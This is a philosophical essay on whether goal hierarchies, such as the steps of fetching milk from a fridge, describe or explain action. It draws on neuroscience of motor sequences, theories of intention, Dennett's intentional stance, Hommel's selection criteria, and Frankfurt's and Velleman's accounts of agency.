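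He also reports that neuroscientists commonly count a stretch of movement as a subact only if the agent has a goal representation for it. This would make the action hierarchy match part of the control hierarchy by definition. The leg's passive swing would no longer be a mismatch, because it wouldn't count as a subact of walking. But then we couldn't draw the tree just by watching Ben go to the fridge, since we would first have to find out which goals he represents. Uithol and colleagues are criticising researchers who start with the tree and use it to draw conclusions about the brain.

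### From a conference to a cup

In *Intentions*, Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) defend a hierarchy of goal representations in which influence doesn't run only downwards. They distinguish three levels of intention, which Pacherie first proposed over a decade earlier.

A distal intention commits a person to doing something later, such as attending a conference. It leads to further planning and has to fit with her other plans and beliefs. A proximal intention ties the plan to her current situation, so that she starts now and deals with what is in front of her. Motor intentions are motor representations that guide the details of the movement. All three continue to control some aspect of the action while it is going on. Through the distal intention, for instance, she keeps checking that the action still makes sense given her reasons for it.

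One motive for adding the motor level was an old puzzle about actions that happen by accident. In Davis's example, John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but when he sees his beloved he feels weak and sinks to his knees. His intention caused him to end up kneeling, but he didn't kneel intentionally. Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that in an ordinary action the intention works through a motor intention, and that in many cases like John's it doesn't.

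The higher intentions don't fully determine the lower ones. An intention to pick up a cup, for example, doesn't specify the grip, the force or the angle of approach. Mylopoulos and Pacherie, following Burnston, say that the intention makes some movements more likely and that perception and context determine the rest.

Two experiments suggest how far the levels depend on each other. McIntosh and Lashley used two well-known British brands of matchbox, one 25 percent larger than the other, and made replicas in the wrong sizes. People opened their hands wider for a shrunken copy of the large brand than for a real box of the small brand, although the two were the same size. In an experiment by Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod, people reached for a target that jumped while their hand was moving. They corrected the reach without trouble, but didn't notice the jump until almost half a second after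 it happened. So a person's knowledge, such as the usual size of a brand's box, affects the motor level, but the motor level can also adjust a movement before she is aware of any need to.

The goals in this hierarchy are related as means to ends or by a kind of specification, and neither is a part-whole relation. Within the distal level, arranging travel and paying the conference fee are means to attending the conference. Between levels, the content becomes more detailed, from picking up the cup to picking it up with a particular grip and amount of force.

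Since the levels differ in their jobs and timescales as well as in what they influence, feedback doesn't destroy the order. The model has a problem of its own, though, because distal and proximal intentions have a sentence-like format and motor intentions don't, and it isn't clear how one kind can guide the other. Mylopoulos and Pacherie propose that motor schemas connect them. A schema for reaching, in this sense, stores the general form of the movement and leaves settings such as the distance to the target and the angle of the elbow open. Shepherd thinks instead that some intentions have both formats at once. (Whether the brain contains discrete states that answer to the name "intention" is a further question.)

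### Looking for parts in the brain

The claim that the brain has a part-whole hierarchy would be much stronger than any of these. According to Uithol and colleagues, the neural state that represents grasping the handle would need one identifiable part that represents reaching towards the handle and another that represents gripping it. The representation of the larger goal would in turn consist of parts like these.

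An order for a cake can list the sponge, filling and icing, or just give a catalogue number. Both specify the same cake, but only the list has parts that stand for parts of the cake. Uithol and colleagues think the premotor neurons that respond to grasping are more like the catalogue number, because researchers knew of no parts of the neurons' activity that had separate meanings. They note that the rate or timing of a neuron's signals might carry further information, but that, as far as they knew, nobody had looked for this in mirror neurons.

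Recent experiments on this question mostly use sequences of movements simpler than fetching milk. In *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements*, Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2026) asked 20 people to move a fingertip from a starting circle through two others and back. The circles were 7 to 11 centimetres wide and people could touch them anywhere, so they tended to round off the corners in ways that depended on which circles came before and after.

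Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel compared the paths with two models. In the flat model, the brain sets all three targets before the movement begins and plans one continuous path. In the hierarchical model, a higher layer links simpler movements and can add a target while the hand is moving. The flat model couldn't produce many of the paths, which fitted a plan where the first two targets formed one movement and the return to the start was a separate movement joined to it. Most people changed their strategy depending on which circles they had to visit.

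Every sequence had the same obvious parts: a first circle, a second circle and the return. If people sometimes planned these as one movement and sometimes as two, the parts of the action didn't determine the units of control. That supports Uithol and colleagues on the mismatch between the two, and it also supports their opponents' view that a higher layer exists. But the evidence comes from the paths' shape, and a flat model with different assumptions might fit more of the paths.

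*Discrete finger sequences are widely represented in human striatum* (2020) reports brain scans of 16 people who learned four sequences of five finger presses. Overall activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, was the same for all four sequences, but the pattern of activity differed between them. This shows that the striatum carries information about which sequence someone is performing, but not whether the pattern represents the individual presses in order or only identifies the sequence as a whole.

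Yewbrey, Mantziara and Kornysheva (2023), in *Cortical Patterns Shift from Sequence Feature Separation during Planning to Integration*, trained 24 people to produce four sequences from memory, each with its own finger order and timing. They separated planning from execution by comparing trials in which people only prepared a sequence with trials in which they also performed it. They report that patterns in the cortex represented features of the sequence separately during planning and integrated them during execution. So a neural code for a sequence can have separable components, at least before the movement starts. But order and timing are features of the whole sequence, not subactions, which are closer to what Uithol and colleagues' condition requires.

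*The human medial temporal lobe represents memory items in their ordinal position* (2025) offers the best candidate for a code with the right kind of parts. It reports patterns in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that recurred whenever a person used a particular finger at its learned place in a sequence. Pressing with a certain finger at a certain point is part of performing the sequence, so here the brain does seem to represent parts of an action in their places. But these patterns may not make up the representation of the whole sequence. The brain might have a separate code for the whole that triggers each press in turn, which would again be a causal hierarchy.

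*Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways* (2026), a paper on a disorder that impairs skilled movement, presents a model that separates movement segments, such as reaching and twisting, from sequences of segments, such as hammering a nail. In this model, a sequence is one action because of its purpose, not just the order of its segments. The paper links the segments mainly to the anterior intraparietal sulcus and premotor cortex, and the structure and goals of sequences to the inferior parietal lobule and lateral prefrontal cortex.

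That division is hard to reconcile with some of the earlier findings. Hamilton and Grafton found that the anterior intraparietal sulcus responds to which object a hand takes, whatever path the hand follows, and the activity of grasping neurons in monkeys' premotor cortex also depends on more than finger movements. Even if the division is right, finding segments and goals in different brain areas would suggest that the segments are not parts of the goal representation.

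## Whether goal structures explain action or only describe it

We might learn something about Ben's trip to the kitchen from the milk tree even if nothing in his brain has the same structure. Uithol and colleagues accept that the tree describes the trip but deny that it explains it.

### The charge of mere description

Suppose someone asks how Ben grasped the fridge handle, and we answer that he reached towards it and closed his whole hand around it. According to Uithol and colleagues, "grasp handle" is just a label for those two movements together, so our answer describes the grasp in more detail without explaining it. They compare this to saying that a human being consists of a trunk, a head, two arms and two legs, which is true but doesn't explain how the body works.

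They also find it hard to imagine an experiment that could refute such a hierarchy, for example by showing that reaching isn't part of grasping the milk box. They think only a conceptual argument could show this. They add that fetching the milk can't cause Ben to walk to the kitchen, because the walk is part of the fetching and nothing causes its own parts.

The point about experiments is too strong, because a hierarchy of a particular action can be wrong, and we can find out that it is. If Carla puts the milk box into Ben's open hand and he closes his fingers around it, he has grasped it without reaching, so reaching isn't part of every grasp. A video could show whether he reached for it on Monday. Other cases are harder to settle. Suppose Ben closes a window on his way to the fridge. This is a step in fetching the milk if he does it to stop a draught from blowing the fridge door shut, but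 not if he is just cold. We could ask him, or see whether he closes it on a warm day with the same draught.

The point about causation is more secure. Some researchers who study dynamical systems describe circular causality, in which the parts together produce a pattern that then affects the parts. For example, when an audience's clapping falls into a rhythm, each person starts to clap in time with it. Uithol and colleagues consider circular causality contentious. They add that even if the idea is right, the pattern only constrains what its parts do and doesn't create them, so it would belong in a causal hierarchy.

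But a whole could still explain its parts, or the parts could explain the whole, unless every explanation has to name a cause, which many philosophers deny.

### Breaking eggs because one is making an omelette

Michael Thompson distinguishes naive explanations, which explain one action by another, from sophisticated ones, which mention a state of mind instead. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, illustrates the naive kind with "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette". A sophisticated explanation would be "I'm breaking those eggs because I want to make an omelette".

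Thompson builds on Anscombe, who identified intentional actions by a special use of the question "Why?". The cook's answer places what she is doing within a larger action that she is still carrying out. Breaking the eggs is part of that action, so "because" here doesn't mean that one caused the other. Other ordinary explanations work the same way. A stone may be wedge-shaped because it is the keystone of an arch, though the arch didn't cause it to have that shape.

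The cook's answer is informative because she could have been making a cake, or showing a child how to crack an egg. We would have different expectations in each case about whether she will look for a frying pan and when she will stop. We can also use the larger action to judge which steps make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Vogler's view with the example of someone who has finished making a salad but obsessively keeps chopping nuts. The chopping is irrational because it no longer contributes to the salad.

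This suggests a partial answer to Uithol and colleagues. Reading the tree upwards can give us a reason for an action. If we see Ben reaching and learn that he is fetching milk, we learn why he is reaching. Reading it downwards only adds detail, as when we already know that Ben grasped the handle and learn that he reached and closed his hand.

Thompson goes further and argues that "want" and "intend" needn't name states of mind that cause actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument using an imaginary society that has only naive explanations. Because the steps of an action come one after another, a cook in this society who hasn't reached the eggs yet would have to say "I'm breaking the eggs because I'm making an omelette, but I'm not breaking the eggs". To avoid confusion, people would learn to say "I'm going to break the eggs". Someone still planning would say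 "I intend to make an omelette", and someone who might not even have started to plan would say "I want to make an omelette". On this view, people use these words to say how far an action has got.

Thompson compares naive explanation, which explains actions by larger actions, to barter. People can exchange goods without money, but money makes sense only where people already exchange things. Similarly, he thinks, talk of wanting and intending depends on the practice of naive explanation.

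His view works best when the larger action is under way. Ma quotes some of Thompson's examples of how loosely we use "is doing": someone taking a nap may be organising the peasantry, and someone reading the paper may be baking a loaf of bread. This loose usage covers pauses, but not actions that nobody could perform. Ma mentions Anscombe's example of a Dublin crowd who believed that Dean Swift could delay an eclipse by issuing an order. If Swift had believed it too, his belief and his aim would have explained the order, but he wouldn't have been delaying an eclipse, so there would have been no larger action for the order to be part of.

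Ma also argues that Thompson leaves out what makes the explanation work. Breaking the eggs is a means to the omelette, and the explanation is correct only if the cook is actually reasoning that way. This seems right. The runner who decided to run a mile only after running the first quarter ran that quarter as part of the mile, but not because she was running a mile. A larger action explains a step only if the person takes that step for the sake of the larger action, which depends on how she connects the two.

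### Explaining a whole by its parts

Thompson explains a part by the whole it belongs to, whereas philosophers who study mechanisms explain a whole by its parts. Uithol and colleagues cite two of these philosophers, Carl Craver and William Bechtel, among others, for the claim that nothing causes its own parts. Craver and Bechtel still give parts and wholes a place in explanation. They distinguish causal explanation from constitutive explanation, which shows how a thing's parts, their activities and their organization make up what the whole does.

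A heart pumps blood because its chambers contract in turn while its valves stop the blood from flowing back. Together, the contractions and the opening and closing of the valves are the pumping, rather than causes of it as a separate, later event. But someone who learns about them still learns how a heart pumps.

By this standard, "a trunk, a head, two arms and two legs" is a poor explanation because it leaves out what the parts do and how they work together. That doesn't show that dividing something into parts can never explain it. The milk tree does somewhat better because it puts the steps in order. Ben has to get up before he can walk, and he has to open the fridge before he can take out the milk. The tree explains how Ben gets from sitting in a chair to holding a milk carton, but not why his legs straighten when they do.

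Craver has also proposed a test for whether something is a component of a mechanism. Changing the component should change what the whole does, and vice versa. If we hold Ben in his chair, he doesn't fetch the milk, and if we get him to fetch the milk, he gets up. So getting up passes both halves of the test. If Ben hums on the way, we can ask him to be quiet and he will still fetch the milk, so the experiment counts against humming as a part.

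Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter object that nobody can change a whole without also changing some of its parts, so the second half of the test isn't an ordinary experiment. When we ask Ben to fetch the milk, for example, we first affect his ears and brain, which then move his legs. His getting up is an effect of our request, not of the fetching. The objection is good, but it doesn't affect what we learn by holding him down.

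A mechanist would also draw a different tree. It would include the three fingers that the nervous system holds back during a precision grip and the tendons that help to swing the leg, because these parts help explain gripping and walking. This hierarchy would explain more, but it wouldn't be a hierarchy of goals, since Ben doesn't aim to stretch his tendons. So mechanists can show that part-whole hierarchies explain how people manage to do things, but not that a goal explains an action by having subgoals as its parts.

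### Goal representations as causes

Suppose Ben has two reasons to go to the kitchen. He wants milk, and he wants to get away from a boring guest. He goes, but only for the milk. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson argued that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. He thought the best account of the difference was that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action.

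This is a problem for Thompson because the walk to the kitchen fits into both fetching milk and escaping the guest. Something has to make it part of one and not the other, and a causal theorist says that this is a state of Ben that exists before the walk and is separate from it. This explanation avoids the charge of mere description, since it names a cause and experiments can show it to be wrong, but it requires Ben to have a state of the right sort.

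Uithol, Burnston and Haselager (2014) argue in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain* that probably no brain state fits the usual idea of an intention. In everyday thought and much of philosophy, an intention to grasp an apple is a distinct state with a definite content. It causes the grasping and stays the same throughout the action, whatever the apple's colour and wherever the person is.

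They point out that the search for such states has produced confusing results. One study found more activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, near the top of the brain, when people attended to their own intentions. Another found signs of the intention to add or subtract in an area further forward, and a third linked the intention to speak with Broca's area and parietal areas. The timing also varies. Benjamin Libet found brain activity related to an action about 300 milliseconds before people reported a conscious intention, while researchers in a later study could predict a choice between two finger movements up to ten seconds before people said they had decided. The disagreement over places is weak evidence, though, because intentions to speak and to subtract could be in different places.

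Uithol and colleagues' stronger evidence concerns the prefrontal cortex, where they think intentions would most likely be if they were anywhere. Joaquín Fuster and colleagues trained monkeys to press a particular colour on a screen after a particular tone, and recorded from more than 300 neurons. Many neurons became more active between the tone and the colours, which suggests that they linked the two. But their activity kept changing during the task and depended on what the monkey had just heard. Uithol and colleagues conclude that the neurons don't behave like an intention to press red, understood as a state that stays the same throughout the action and doesn't depend on context.

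They also explain why an intention might appear to be there when it isn't. In the experiment on adding and subtracting, researchers could predict people's choices from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex 71 percent of the time. But the participants chose before they saw any numbers, so no context could have affected the activity. And with only two options, the brain is bound to respond somewhat differently to each.

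A model by Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene shows how a gradual process can produce what looks like a sudden decision in Libet's experiments, where people moved a finger whenever they felt like it. The model works like a leaky bucket under an irregular drip, with the finger moving as soon as the water reaches a certain mark. The water level rises and falls continuously, but the finger either moves or doesn't. If we look only at the last moments before each movement, we see the water rising, as though a decision to move had already been made.

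The best reply is that a goal representation doesn't have to be an intention of this strict kind. It has to stand for a goal and help guide behaviour, which it can do even if it depends on context and involves many neurons. Changing activity also doesn't show that what the neurons represent is changing. In 2017, John Murray and colleagues reported that while monkeys remembered a stimulus, the activity of single prefrontal neurons changed, but a pattern across the whole population continued to carry the information. Because the monkeys were remembering a stimulus rather than a goal, this shows only that the brain can work in this way.

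Uithol and colleagues do not rule out this reply. They want neuroscientists to explain how states "stable enough to plan and control action" can arise in such a changeable system, and they accept that descriptions in terms of discrete states can be useful at the start of an investigation.

Hommel also answers them directly. He takes seriously the possibility that there are no intentions in the brain, but thinks that three sets of findings show "at least something we should be able to find". First, people represent the expected effects of an action before they act. If a movement will bring up a picture of a face or a house, brain areas that respond to faces or houses become active beforehand. Second, people respond to a mismatch between what they expected and what happened. Those who press the wrong key often press the right one immediately afterwards, and even if they don't, they tend to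 be slower on the next trial. Third, people behave differently in the same surroundings depending, for instance, on whether they are hungry.

Hommel admits that the brain activity before a movement could be a by-product rather than a cause. Observing the brain can't rule this out, but changing the representation and seeing whether the behaviour changes would help. The devaluation experiments come close to doing this. Rats that had learned to dislike a food pressed the lever for it less, even before pressing had brought them any more of it. So some state of the rats concerned with the food, whatever its form, affected their behaviour.

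The 2014 argument therefore succeeds against the view that a simple, unchanging mental state for "fetch milk" controls what Ben does. It doesn't show that his goal representations play no part in causing his walk.

### Goals in the observer's interpretation

Other accounts don't require the agent to represent its goal. Daniel Dennett held that we treat something as having beliefs and goals when we take the "intentional stance" towards it. We assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict what it will do. If the predictions are good enough, in Dennett's view there is no further question about whether it really has the goal. He gave the example of a programmer who said of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know when playing against the program, although no line of its code explicitly represented that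 goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, draw a sceptical conclusion from views like Dennett's. They discuss a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, who count a mouse in a maze as directed towards some cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is doing its best to get the cheese. They object that we could describe the goal in many ways. The mouse might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If a list of conditions describes a goal, we can always add another condition to get a slightly different goal, which may predict the same moves. They conclude that the measure is of how well a model fits the mouse, not of an objective property of the mouse.

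An experimenter can answer some of these questions by changing the cheese, as researchers changed the flavour of the mice's drink. If no possible test could distinguish two goals, there may be no fact about which one an animal has, but there are still many other facts about its goals. Similarly, Norway has a longer coastline than Belgium even though the length of a coastline depends on how finely we measure it.

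Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers that determine what it does). These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that goals aren't directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But if no single set of weights works for both tasks, the difference between the tasks must be somewhere in the weights, and the programs failed to find it.

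A more serious worry about interpretation is that prediction isn't always explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Dennett could reply that a goal identifies a real pattern in behaviour that we would miss if we looked only at muscles and nerves. If the hall door had been locked, Ben would have gone round through the garden, and if the fridge had been empty, he might have tried next door. We can infer all this from his goal, which is more than we can infer about a storm from a barometer reading. But we still can't infer what in Ben produces the pattern, because a machine that looked up every response in an enormous table could show the same pattern for quite different reasons.

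Skinner, the best-known behaviour analyst, explained behaviour by its past consequences. Ramnerö and Törneke quote his example of a man who says "I am looking for my glasses". Skinner took this to mean that the man had lost his glasses and would stop searching once he found them, or that such behaviour had led him to them before. For Skinner, the goal is shorthand, and the consequences of earlier searches explain the present one.

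Ramnerö and Törneke see a difficulty with goals that have no precedent. Nobody has achieved world peace, so the consequences of achieving it can't have shaped anyone's behaviour. They propose to explain such goals by what people learn from verbal rules and from relations between words. This may work for people who campaign for peace, but it won't work for rats. The rats in the devaluation experiments had never experienced a bad consequence of pressing the lever. Skinner's account would have to combine their history with the lever and their separate history with the food, and it is hard to see how the rats could combine the two without an internal state that reflects both.

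*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) treats describing goal-directed activity in living things as a necessary first step towards investigating the mechanisms behind it. One goal of such activity is to supply the body's tissues with enough nutrition. According to the paper, actions start and stop depending on markers for such goals, not on the goals themselves. For example, a person stops eating when she feels full, long before most of the food has reached her tissues. If so, we need to know the goal to see what eating is for and when it has gone wrong, but we need to know the marker to explain why she stopped eating.

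Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also place goals in a pattern, but one that involves both body and surroundings. They describe goals as temporary attractors, states that a system tends to move towards, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. An attractor helps to explain why different starting points lead to the same result. But a marble has an attractor too, so a goal must involve something more. They look for this in the way a living thing maintains itself, which sets a standard that its behaviour can fail to meet.

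### Many criteria instead of one goal

Hommel complains that theories of goals are often circular. Psychologists see behaviour that looks goal-directed to them, infer a goal in the person's head, and then use that goal to explain the behaviour. He gives an example from another field, where some psychologists explain the difficulty of doing two things at once by saying that people have a system with limited capacity. Hommel is making the same complaint about causes that Uithol and colleagues make about hierarchies.

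His own theory starts from what he calls event files. When someone grasps a cup, the brain links the motor pattern with codes for the movement's effects, such as "grasp" and "cup", and perhaps with the information that the movement was quick and easy. Later, activating one of these codes tends to activate the whole file, including the motor pattern, so a person can use the code for an effect to produce the movement that causes it.

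Several event files usually fit what the person wants, and they compete. Hommel proposes that selection criteria determine the outcome. These criteria come from biological drives such as thirst, acquired needs such as the need for achievement, and instructions the person has just received. The person carries out the action in the file that best matches all the active criteria.

As a simplified illustration, suppose Ben is thirsty, and the criteria have the following strengths:

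| Criterion | Strength | Milk in the fridge | Cola on the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieves thirst | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Is quick | 2 | No | Yes |
| Is healthy | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | **4** | **5** |

Ben drinks the cola. If he stops being in a hurry, the second criterion drops to 0, and the milk wins 4 to 3. He then goes to the kitchen, and anyone watching would say that his goal was to fetch milk. But no representation of fetching milk controlled his behaviour from the start. The goal the observer attributes to him results from a competition between criteria, none of which is about milk.

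Hommel's account explains why people's behaviour is often less coherent than a tree of goals suggests. Since the criteria have different sources and change in strength at different speeds, Hommel doesn't expect the resulting behaviour always to be rational. Someone on a diet may walk past the biscuits all morning and then eat three at lunchtime, without having replaced one overall goal with another.

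Ben still has goal representations, because a criterion such as "relieves thirst" stands for something his action is meant to achieve and helps guide what he does. Hommel's theory removes only the single goal at the top. The criteria can also take any of the three forms, because event files can include codes for an action (grasping), an object (the cup) and a resulting state. Ben's brain can choose between event files without breaking any of them down into parts.

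The theory can also become circular. If Ben unexpectedly chooses tea, we can always say that another criterion favoured it. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the criteria independently, for instance by how long someone has gone without water, and then predict the choice. One prediction Hommel draws from the theory is that someone's choices should vary more from one occasion to the next if she intends only to grasp something than if she intends to grasp a cup quickly and accurately, because more event files should match the less specific intention. This is testable, but most other theories would predict it too.

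### The spider and the boy

Even if one of these accounts fully explained why Ben's legs carry him to the kitchen, it might not explain what makes the walk something Ben does, and not just something that happens to his body.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference in *The Problem of Action* with two spiders. One walks across the floor. The other's legs make the same movements because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is doing anything. Frankfurt thinks the same difference separates a person raising her arm from her arm merely going up. He chose a spider to show that acting doesn't require the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

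Frankfurt objected that causal theories distinguish actions from other movements by what happened beforehand. He thought the difference lay in whether the agent was guiding the movement as it happened. A causal theorist can accept this and explain guidance by causes too, such as a state that keeps correcting the movement. But a mechanism in the body also controls how much our pupils widen when the light fades, and Frankfurt pointed out that this movement has a purpose even though the person doesn't guide it. So guidance by something inside the person isn't enough to make a movement an action, because the person has to be the one guiding it.

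David Velleman's *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) makes a related objection to the usual causal story, in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. Velleman argues that nobody in this story does anything, because the person is only the place where these events occur. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, but they quarrel and the friendship ends. Later he realises that old grievances had led him to decide to end it, and that this decision had made his remarks sharp. His desires caused the decision and the decision caused the words, but he may feel that his resentment was speaking rather than he himself.

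Velleman added another motive, a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which plays the agent's role in deciding between the others. Christine Korsgaard looks instead to how the whole person is organised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compares a person to a state, whose actions count as its own only if they result from the procedures in its constitution. Likewise, an action is mine if it results from principles by which I govern myself, and not from whichever part of me happened to be strongest.

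On this view, Hommel's competition would explain why Ben fetched the milk without showing that he was the author of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions how much unity a person needs. A state that tried to make everything within its borders its own action would be totalitarian. Most states leave a good deal to markets, which have rules but no one in charge of the results. Perhaps a person can also leave the choice between milk and cola to the strongest criterion and still be the one who chooses.

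A causal theorist can also deny that the theory leaves out the agent. Explaining how acids and enzymes break down toast in Ben's gut doesn't leave out Ben's digesting it, because his digesting it consists in that process. In the same way, Ben's fetching the milk may consist in his goal representations, muscles and senses working together as they should. But it is hard to say what "as they should" means without mentioning that Ben is in control, since the widening pupils show that working properly isn't sufficient.

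Velleman's and Korsgaard's accounts probably don't identify what all agents share. Frankfurt's first spider acts when it walks, but it presumably has no desire to act in accordance with reasons and no principles by which it governs itself. The accounts may still be right about what it takes for a person to endorse what she does.

The second spider shows that a movement can have a goal structure, and a goal representation can explain it, even when the thing that moves isn't an agent. Suppose the boy wants to get the spider to the edge of a table. He lifts its legs one after another, each step is part of the journey, and his representation of the edge guides every step. But the goal is the boy's, and the spider isn't walking.
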